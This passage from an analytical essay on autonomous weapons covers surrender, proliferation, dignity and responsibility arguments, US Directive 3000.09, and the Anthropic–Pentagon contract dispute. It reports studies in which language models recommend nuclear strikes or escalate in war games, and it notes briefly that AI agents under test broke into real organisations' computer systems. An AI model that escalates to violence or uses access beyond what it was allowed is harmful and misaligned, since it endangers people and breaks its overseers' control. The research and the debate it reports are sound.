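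Surrender is harder to handle. When a soldier raises his hands to a piloted drone, the operator can see him and break off the attack. Once a drone has locked on and lost its link, nobody sees the gesture. Terminal guidance is no worse than artillery in this respect, since nobody can recall a shell in flight either, but it removes an advantage of piloted drones. A drone that searches for its own targets and attacks "persons" would have to distinguish a man giving up from one reaching for a rifle, and a wounded man from one lying in ambush, which is far harder than recognising a truck. Its makers could limit it to vehicles and equipment, which would protect soldiers on foot but not a crew trying to surrender from inside their vehicle.

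### Spread to armed groups

The parts are cheap and easy to buy. Nvidia doesn't sell its Jetson Orin computer in Russia but says it is widely available from resellers. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Ukrainian intelligence reported in August 2026 that it had found one in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated the computer to March 2025, long after the West restricted such exports. Export controls did not keep the computer out of Russia, so they are unlikely to stop an armed group that needs 20 of them.

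Software also spreads. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available AI models on combat footage. Enemies learn from captured drones, and two Russian technical reports analysed a damaged Bumblebee. An armed group would find it harder to build reliable target recognition because it lacks Ukraine's thousands of hours of video. But a group that means to attack a crowd doesn't need software that can tell soldiers from civilians, so the difficulty of making these drones accurate would restrain careful users more than careless ones.

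None of the Ukrainian cases involves an armed group, and the Libyan case is too uncertain to count as a precedent. Terminal guidance is the more immediate concern because it is already in mass use and works with ordinary drones. It would make jamming the pilot's signal, one of the main defences for guards at an airport or stadium, less effective.

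## The arguments for human control over lethal decisions, and the replies

Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about weapons that choose their own targets long before Ukrainian crews flew drones that could finish an attack on their own. Some of their objections concern the limits of current weapons, which better software might fix, while others would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) takes this distinction from the ICRC. The distinction matters for policy because objections to poor software justify a restriction only until the software improves.

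### Dignity

In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged it morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". One reason is dignity, since a killer that cannot grasp what it means to take a life wrongs the person it kills. Because a machine cannot grasp this, the argument goes, it wrongs a soldier by selecting and killing him, even if another soldier could lawfully have shot him.

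Christof Heyns argued in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN Human Rights Council that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. His reason, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns*, was that machines "lack morality and mortality". The Vatican agrees, and its envoy in Geneva, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, argues that a program can make a choice but only a person can make a decision, because deciding involves weighing such things as human dignity (Catholic Herald, 2025). In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted part of his first encyclical, a letter on church teaching, to AI in war, writing that lethal decisions must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026).

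The usual reply to the dignity argument is that people killed by accepted weapons are treated no better. Suppose an officer fires a cruise missile at a headquarters 500 kilometres away and kills a cook whom nobody in the chain of command knew about. Nobody considered the cook as an individual, yet few people think cruise missiles are evil in themselves. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, concedes part of this point in *Robots and respect*. He writes that the dignity argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing, and that if the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, its use is disrespectful only by convention.

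Sparrow thinks convention is enough to justify a ban. Conventions can matter. Mutilating a corpse cannot hurt the dead man, but it is a crime for soldiers to do it because nearly everyone understands it as an insult. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow's paper of the same name, argues that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory".

The cruise missile example seems to defeat the claim that a machine's victim always suffers a special wrong, but there is still a difference of degree. The officer judged that this building, on this day, was worth attacking despite the expected harm. Someone who sends a drone to hunt soldiers over 20 square kilometres for two hours has made a judgement only about soldiers in general, and nobody makes one about the particular man who is trying to surrender. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that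 target people, weaker against weapons that target trucks, and irrelevant to weapons that shoot down unmanned missiles.

*Banning killer robots*, by Symons, quotes a related objection from Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, that algorithms would translate human lives into numbers and so reduce people to objects. But a human planner who enters harm to villagers as a penalty of 2.1 does the same thing, so the objection applies to a way of planning as much as to a type of weapon. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic killing by machine would also dehumanise the people who order it and erode their moral restraint. Evidence could in principle support or refute this claim, since it is about behaviour. The Israeli officers' accounts of approving Lavender's names in seconds fit the claim, but in those cases a person approved every strike.

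### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction. The aircraft has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a pilot had done it, a court would try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial in the pilot's place:

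1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin".
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Moreover, a weapon that learns from experience can act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine, and not the commander, chose the target.
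4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility makes sense only for something that we could punish, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. A child makes decisions that the commanding officer doesn't control, but isn't mature enough to bear the blame for them. Armies could declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would be unjust to the commander.

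The natural reply is that the commander is responsible for deciding to use the weapon. Somebody who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is to blame for the bites, although the dog chose whom to bite. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for the weapons that existed in 2007. He compares them to long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He thinks the reasoning fails once a machine has something like its own beliefs and goals. A drone that compares a camera image with a list of vehicles is much closer to the shell, so Sparrow's argument has little force against the searching drones in Ukraine. It would have more force against a weapon whose software kept learning in the field.

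Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's premise that a just war requires an individual to be responsible for every death. In their view, what matters is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. If it saved ten of its owner's soldiers but killed five more villagers, the injustice would lie in shifting the danger onto the villagers, whether or not a court could find someone to blame. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

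The law has a similar gap, though it is narrower than people sometimes suppose. A state must answer for violations by its armed forces even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. Criminal guilt is harder to establish, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A commander who sends out a well-tested weapon in good faith, and learns afterwards that it destroyed a bus, has probably committed no crime. The same is true of most honest human mistakes. After a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado in 2003, nobody was disciplined, but investigators could ask the crew what they had seen and believed, and the answers led to changes. With an autonomous weapon, investigators would depend on its records, so requiring weapons to keep them would do more for accountability than finding somebody to punish.

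A version of the problem also arises when a person has the final say. Sparrow's example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot for firing. Sparrow published this four years after Patriot crews had made that kind of mistake, though he doesn't discuss those cases.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that a system must meet before use. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people using it. If a bus full of children is a reason not to fire, the weapon must hold fire when one appears. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its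 effects.

By these conditions, approving a launch is not enough for control. The crew who shot down the Tornado approved the launch, but the software had not responded to the fact that the aircraft was friendly, and the crew's instructors had taught them to trust the software. An anti-ship missile that chooses among warships in a stretch of sea with no other ships could satisfy both conditions, although no one approves the final choice. But the conditions are hard to turn into a test, because tracking is a matter of degree and an army could satisfy tracing on paper by naming an officer who had taken a two-day course.

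### The law's demand for judgement

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch also object on legal grounds. Distinction and proportionality depend on context, and a weapon that only matches sensor readings to a target profile cannot tell a fighter with a rifle from a farmer carrying one to guard his goats. It will therefore attack people the law protects. A separate version of the argument applies even if the weapon is accurate. These judgements are legally assigned to people, so a commander who leaves them to a machine has not done what the law requires.

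Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long replied that machines might one day obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic, seek revenge or need to shoot first to save its own life. Suppose a car drives towards a checkpoint at 50 kilometres an hour and ignores a signal to stop. A soldier who would die if the car carried a bomb may fire when it is 50 metres away. A robot could wait until it was 10 metres away, which would give the driver almost three more seconds to brake. Now suppose 100 cars ignore the signal, one carries a bomb, and 80 of the others would stop in those three seconds. The soldier would fire on 99 harmless cars and the robot on 19.

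Michael Schmitt, an American legal scholar, argues that a weapon is not inherently unlawful just because some uses of it would be. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians could still be lawful in a desert or at sea where there are no civilians. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that states should develop standards for autonomous weapons within the existing law of war. They think a ban would be unworkable and might block weapons that would reduce civilian harm.

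Schmitt's point seems right, but it supports restricting where armies may use these weapons as much as it supports allowing them. Arkin's claim is about what future machines might do, and *Crimes of Dispassion* criticises such accounts as too abstract and idealised. In the checkpoint example, a robot that a soldier steers by radio from a bunker could wait just as long as an autonomous one, because neither puts a soldier in danger. Autonomy adds something only if the radio link fails or the soldier reacts too slowly.

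A commander can make in advance some of the judgements that people have a duty to make. An officer who has just watched an empty field for an hour can reasonably judge that an attack there during the next ten minutes would be lawful, but can say little about whether an attack on a town several days later would be.

### Unpredictability

Unlike an ordinary program, one that learns from examples has no list of rules for engineers to read, and it may fail in new conditions, as the early Maven models did. War produces unfamiliar cases, partly because the enemy tries to create them, so nobody can be sure how a learned system will behave in combat.

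Rare errors are also hard to find by testing, as in the DASH trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes a catastrophic error in fewer than one attack in 1,000, its makers would need about 3,000 independent tests in realistic conditions without such an error.

Changes that ought to make no difference can alter a language model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country on the last move of a board game. The country could use nuclear weapons against a rival that had none and could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of 30 runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the figure for the English prompt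 to 93 per cent.

Five other models launched in most runs in every language. That result is harder to interpret because the prompt presented the task as a game, told the model to win and did not mention civilians. A model that launched may only have been playing the game as described. But the game was the same in both languages, so its framing cannot explain why Sonnet's answers differed.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured consistency more directly. They put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models in thousands of variations, and asked every question five times. In crises where a country had to decide how far to escalate, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of questions. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give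 five identical answers only 44 per cent of the time. It is more worrying that for 24 per cent of these questions a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others.

AI agents have more opportunities to go wrong, because they carry out the steps they choose. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had broken into the computer systems of real organisations, which neither company had intended. Those agents were not military systems, but *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports that developers are already building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine sensor data or manage battles.

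Defenders can reply that this evidence has little to do with drones. Software that recognises trucks cannot write a message or break into a computer, and its mistakes would mostly be about trucks. People are unpredictable too. Designers can also limit the damage without understanding the software, because a drone with a 20-minute battery and a small warhead can do only so much harm. Such limits are easy to build into a weapon, but much harder to impose on an agent that sends recommendations to a dozen headquarters.

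### Escalation

According to Defence Connect's *‘No algorithm can make war morally acceptable’*, the encyclical warns that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible". Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die, so they may use force sooner if machines take the soldiers' place. Once fighting starts, automated systems on both sides can react to each other before anyone has time to ask whether the first shot was a mistake, which would make the war more likely to spread.

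On the other hand, a country that loses a machine may feel less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate. Cheap, uncrewed weapons could cause more small clashes while making each one less likely to become a war, and nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

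Another danger is that AI advisers will recommend escalation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the options those people see. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and most chose violent or nuclear actions, though rarely.

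*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of a game against itself. The table shows in how many of those 14 it reached or passed each level.

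| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The first column may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne ranks a threat of strategic attack above tactical use, so a model that went straight to the threat would seem to count in that column without having fired anything. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to simulate accidents. (The model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.)

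No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one, though the games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain part of the change. A model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline might therefore give very different advice just before an ultimatum expires.

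Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use than Payne did. In their crisis questions the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and to use them in under 2 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Payne's games gave models a new chance to choose nuclear use on each turn. A model with a 2 per cent chance of doing so per turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. The rest may come from the format, since Payne's games had winners and losers, while Jensen and colleagues asked single questions. Their models also chose nuclear options three times as often when advising North Korea (31 per cent) as when advising the United States (10 per cent). This may reflect real differences in doctrine, but the study was not designed to distinguish doctrine from bias.

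Neither study included people, so neither shows that models are more warlike than human advisers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with older models. In the study, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and language models then simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The models were in some ways more aggressive than the experts, for instance in being more willing to use a new AI weapon, but they were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. Telling a model that its simulated players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the players' actions, which suggests that the model was a poor stand-in for real people.

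In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reply that users can control these tendencies. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored how violent each country's actions were. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero lowered the average score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting lowered it by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks, though there had been only about six across ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are "premature".

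The improvement is large for such simple changes, but it comes from one model, and the game didn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered at once would have scored very well. Less randomness also makes a model's answers more consistent, which is good only if the answers are good. Gemini was the most consistent model in Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often. An officer could also add a sentence about showing resolve instead of one about de-escalation.

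### The case for autonomous weapons

Speed is probably the strongest positive argument for autonomous weapons. Military writers describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the side that finishes first wins. Cantrell, in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects the cycle to keep getting shorter, which favours machines. Suppose 40 attack drones will all reach a ship within two minutes. If an officer needs six seconds to approve each shot, the crew can fire at only 20 of them. Sparrow, who opposes these weapons, accepts that having a person approve every shot may become a disadvantage in such fights, and that the enemy will attack the radio links needed for remote approval.

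This argument applies mainly to defence against fast weapons. An officer could also approve a ship's defence as a whole, allowing the ship to shoot at anything that flies towards it within five kilometres during the next ten minutes.

A second reason for autonomy is that it can save lives. Commanders have a duty to their soldiers as well as to civilians, and autonomy can protect drone pilots, as in Ukraine. Autonomous weapons could also spare civilians if they were more accurate than the artillery they replaced, but armed forces have published almost no comparisons of the two.

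The argument from rivals is that a country gains nothing by abstaining alone. Sparrow expects that once one nation can deploy weapons without human oversight, all nations will have a powerful incentive to do the same. The strength of that incentive depends on how much a country gains from deploying alone. Suppose two rivals each score the result as 3 if both abstain, 1 if both deploy and 0 if only the other deploys. If deploying alone is worth 4, each does better by deploying, whether or not the other does. So both deploy and end up with 1 instead of 3.

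Now suppose that deploying alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the advantage soon fades. If *q* is the chance that the rival abstains, abstaining is worth 3*q* on average and deploying is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Abstaining is better whenever *q* is above one half. A treaty could then work by making each side confident enough that the other will abstain, whereas in the first case it would also need penalties for cheating. Supporters of a treaty and sceptics often disagree about which case is closer to reality, and the war in Ukraine hasn't settled the question.

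Confidence usually comes from verification, and the sceptics have a strong point here. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that needs an operator may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can change one into the other with a software update after the inspectors leave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not that the answer was lawful. The proofs can also be slow to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which the proof for a single run of a mid-sized language model took 803 seconds.

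Past treaties are mixed precedents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows surprise "challenge inspections", but no member has ever requested one. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors either, yet armies do not blind each other's soldiers with lasers on any significant scale. Those lasers had only modest military value, so the ban is an encouraging precedent for banning weapons that hunt people only if armies come to see those weapons as similarly dispensable.

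### Three kinds of restriction

Few serious proposals would ban every autonomous weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and to regulate the rest. Campaigners and scholars have proposed three main kinds of rule, and the table applies each to weapons and software like those in the earlier cases.

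| System | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Human approval of each strike | Limits on area, time and type of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode against missiles | Allows | Forbids | Allows within the limits |
| Drone that a pilot has locked onto a soldier | Probably allows, since a person chose the target | Allows | Allows |
| Drone that searches for soldiers | Forbids | Forbids | Allows within the limits, unless they exclude people as targets |
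| Drone that searches for trucks | Allows | Forbids | Allows within the limits |
| A list of suspects like Lavender's | Doesn't apply | Allows, if an officer approves each strike | Doesn't apply |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the best response to the dignity argument. It would also address the problem of surrender on foot, though not for the crew of a truck. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* calls for such a ban, as does Owuamanam's guest post on the ICRC's blog, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). The post also argues that automated force will do the most harm to people who can neither build nor resist it. The ban would not affect air defence and would constrain armies relatively little, though they could not leave machines to guard a trench against infantry. But an army could evade it by setting the target profile to "rifle"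 or "motorcycle".

Requiring a person to approve each strike, which is close to what Asaro proposed, responds to the responsibility argument by ensuring that a person chose every target. It would restrict armies the most of the three rules, because it would forbid automatic defence against a large missile attack and drones that search for targets without a communications link. It also protects civilians less than it seems to. Officers who approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds would have complied, and so would the ground commander at Barisha. To be effective, the rule would also have to specify what the person must know and how long they must have to decide.

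Limits on area, time and type of target reduce mistaken attacks even if nobody is supervising the weapon. Suppose a drone that hunts military trucks mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. If it passes 1,000 civilian vehicles, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a target is 63 per cent. If the operator restricts the same drone to a short stretch of road for a few minutes and it passes only 50, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The limits also help the commander predict the weapon's effects, which helps with the legal duty to take precautions. But the limits have to be specific numbers, and an area of five square kilometres may be cautious in a desert but reckless in a city. They also make the weapon less useful against moving targets.

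The three rules can be combined. A state could forbid autonomous weapons that target people, limit the others to searching a small area for a short time, and require a person to approve each strike when civilians are nearby and the communications link works. The exception for a broken link would need careful wording, because otherwise an army could avoid the approval rule by building drones without antennas.

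## United States rules and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, American forces could use a drone that searches for enemy soldiers by itself if senior officials approved it before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, though people sometimes describe it that way. The revision left the core of the policy unchanged, according to the Pentagon's own announcement (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

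### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself counts as autonomous even if somebody is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only what an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

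The operator can select a group, but it has to be a specific one, such as a column of tanks on a particular road, rather than enemy tanks in general. A missile fired at that column is therefore semi-autonomous even if it selects which tank to hit, while a drone sent to attack any tank in a district is autonomous.

The directive covers only weapons, and it excludes mines, cyber operations and unguided munitions. Maven is not a weapon, so the directive does not regulate how it finds and ranks targets, no matter how heavily the approving officer relies on it. The table shows how these rules would apply if American forces used systems like those in the earlier cases.

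| System | Category | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot has locked onto a target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | No |
| Drone that searches a wide area for trucks | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that searches a wide area for soldiers | Autonomous | Yes |
| A list of suspects like Lavender's | Outside the directive | No |

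### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of weapons covered by the directive must let users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgement by approving each shot, or by deciding that an area contains only enemy vehicles and sending a drone there for ten minutes.

The rules also require a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

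A flexible standard makes sense because a ship's crew under missile attack cannot judge each shot as carefully as a staff planning a strike on a bridge. But outsiders have little means of showing that a weapon fails to meet it. Suppose two officials disagree about a drone that will hunt trucks over 20 square kilometres for two hours. One thinks the commander's choice of area is enough judgement, and the other wants a person to look at each truck. The directive's text does not settle the disagreement. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about these weapons.

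### The senior review

The directive restricts autonomous weapons mainly through the review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it. The head of research joins them for the first decision and the head of purchasing for the second. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that lawyers have examined the weapon, and that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon must pass both reviews again.

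Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. That limit would not have protected the aircrews that Patriot missiles killed in 2003, because a crewed aircraft presumably counts as equipment. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but the services must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it.

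It is hard to tell how often the review has been used. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official would not discuss individual weapons. The armed forces may have had few weapons that needed a review, or they may have kept the reviews secret. They may also have classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous, which outsiders could not detect.

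### The 2026 doctrine and the 90-day deadline

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the guide to how the armed forces choose what to attack, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and described its new chapter on the future in a report that NDTV republished. The chapter says that a person now initiates actions, but it foresees systems in which AI initiates them and a person monitors, which would move that person from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and enemies' own AI may make "completely autonomous systems" necessary.

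The same doctrine warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It describes exclusive reliance on AI as a serious moral and legal problem that calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever software they use. The edition also includes more on reducing civilian harm than the September 2024 edition.

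The doctrine doesn't authorise any weapon, and the directive already allowed both supervised and unsupervised autonomy. But planners now have official encouragement to expect it. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" can be true of present practice while the doctrine describes a different arrangement for the future. The assurance also doesn't define which decisions count as critical.

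In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national-security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver (2026), *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new directive or what one would change. Members of Congress may know more, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days.

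An update could matter a great deal even if it left the phrase about human judgement unchanged. If new definitions allowed "all enemy vehicles in this district" to count as a group that an operator has selected, a drone searching for trucks would immediately become semi-autonomous and would no longer need senior approval. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) for updating the definitions without replacing them, at a time when people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

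### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that will build and provide drones and other robotic systems for all the services (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command doesn't exist yet, and a planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get it working. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, and it does not address who authorizes an attack.

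Accounts differ on whether Hegseth needs Congress to create the command. Vincent reports that a new command of this type requires a law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did with US Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The planning team's memo suggests that the team won't wait for Congress, noting that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if no law passes.

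Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. The command would have more limited purchasing powers than Hegseth described. According to National Law Review, the provision is only in the Senate bill, and it may not survive into the final act. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to report each year on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision bans a weapon or sets how much control a person must have.

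The Army is already acting on Hegseth's plan. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up fielding of several kinds of autonomous systems by fiscal 2028, including resupply boats and "autonomous fires" (artillery). The boats fall outside Directive 3000.09 if they are unarmed. The artillery would need the senior review if it selected its own targets, so the reviewers may soon have much more work or face pressure to grant waivers.

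### The two limits Anthropic wanted

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about a contract for language models. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, most of which is undisputed.

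Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The company also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address.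 Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth held that no company should have a veto over military operations. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is true, officers would understandably refuse, because they could not wait for an answer during a missile attack.

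The Pentagon also denied wanting what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. The two positions still differed, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after a review, so a lawful use could include putting Claude inside one. The Pentagon could also loosen the directive during the contract, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to change a contractual limit.

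### The supply-chain label

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

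Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally applied the label under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

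Anthropic sued in two courts, as the two laws required, and both the early and final rulings conflicted. In the early rulings, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company in March, but three appeals judges in Washington declined to suspend the other label in April. They weighed a limited financial loss for one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

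| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Main reason for the label | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract clause |
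| Result | Label unlawful | Label upheld |

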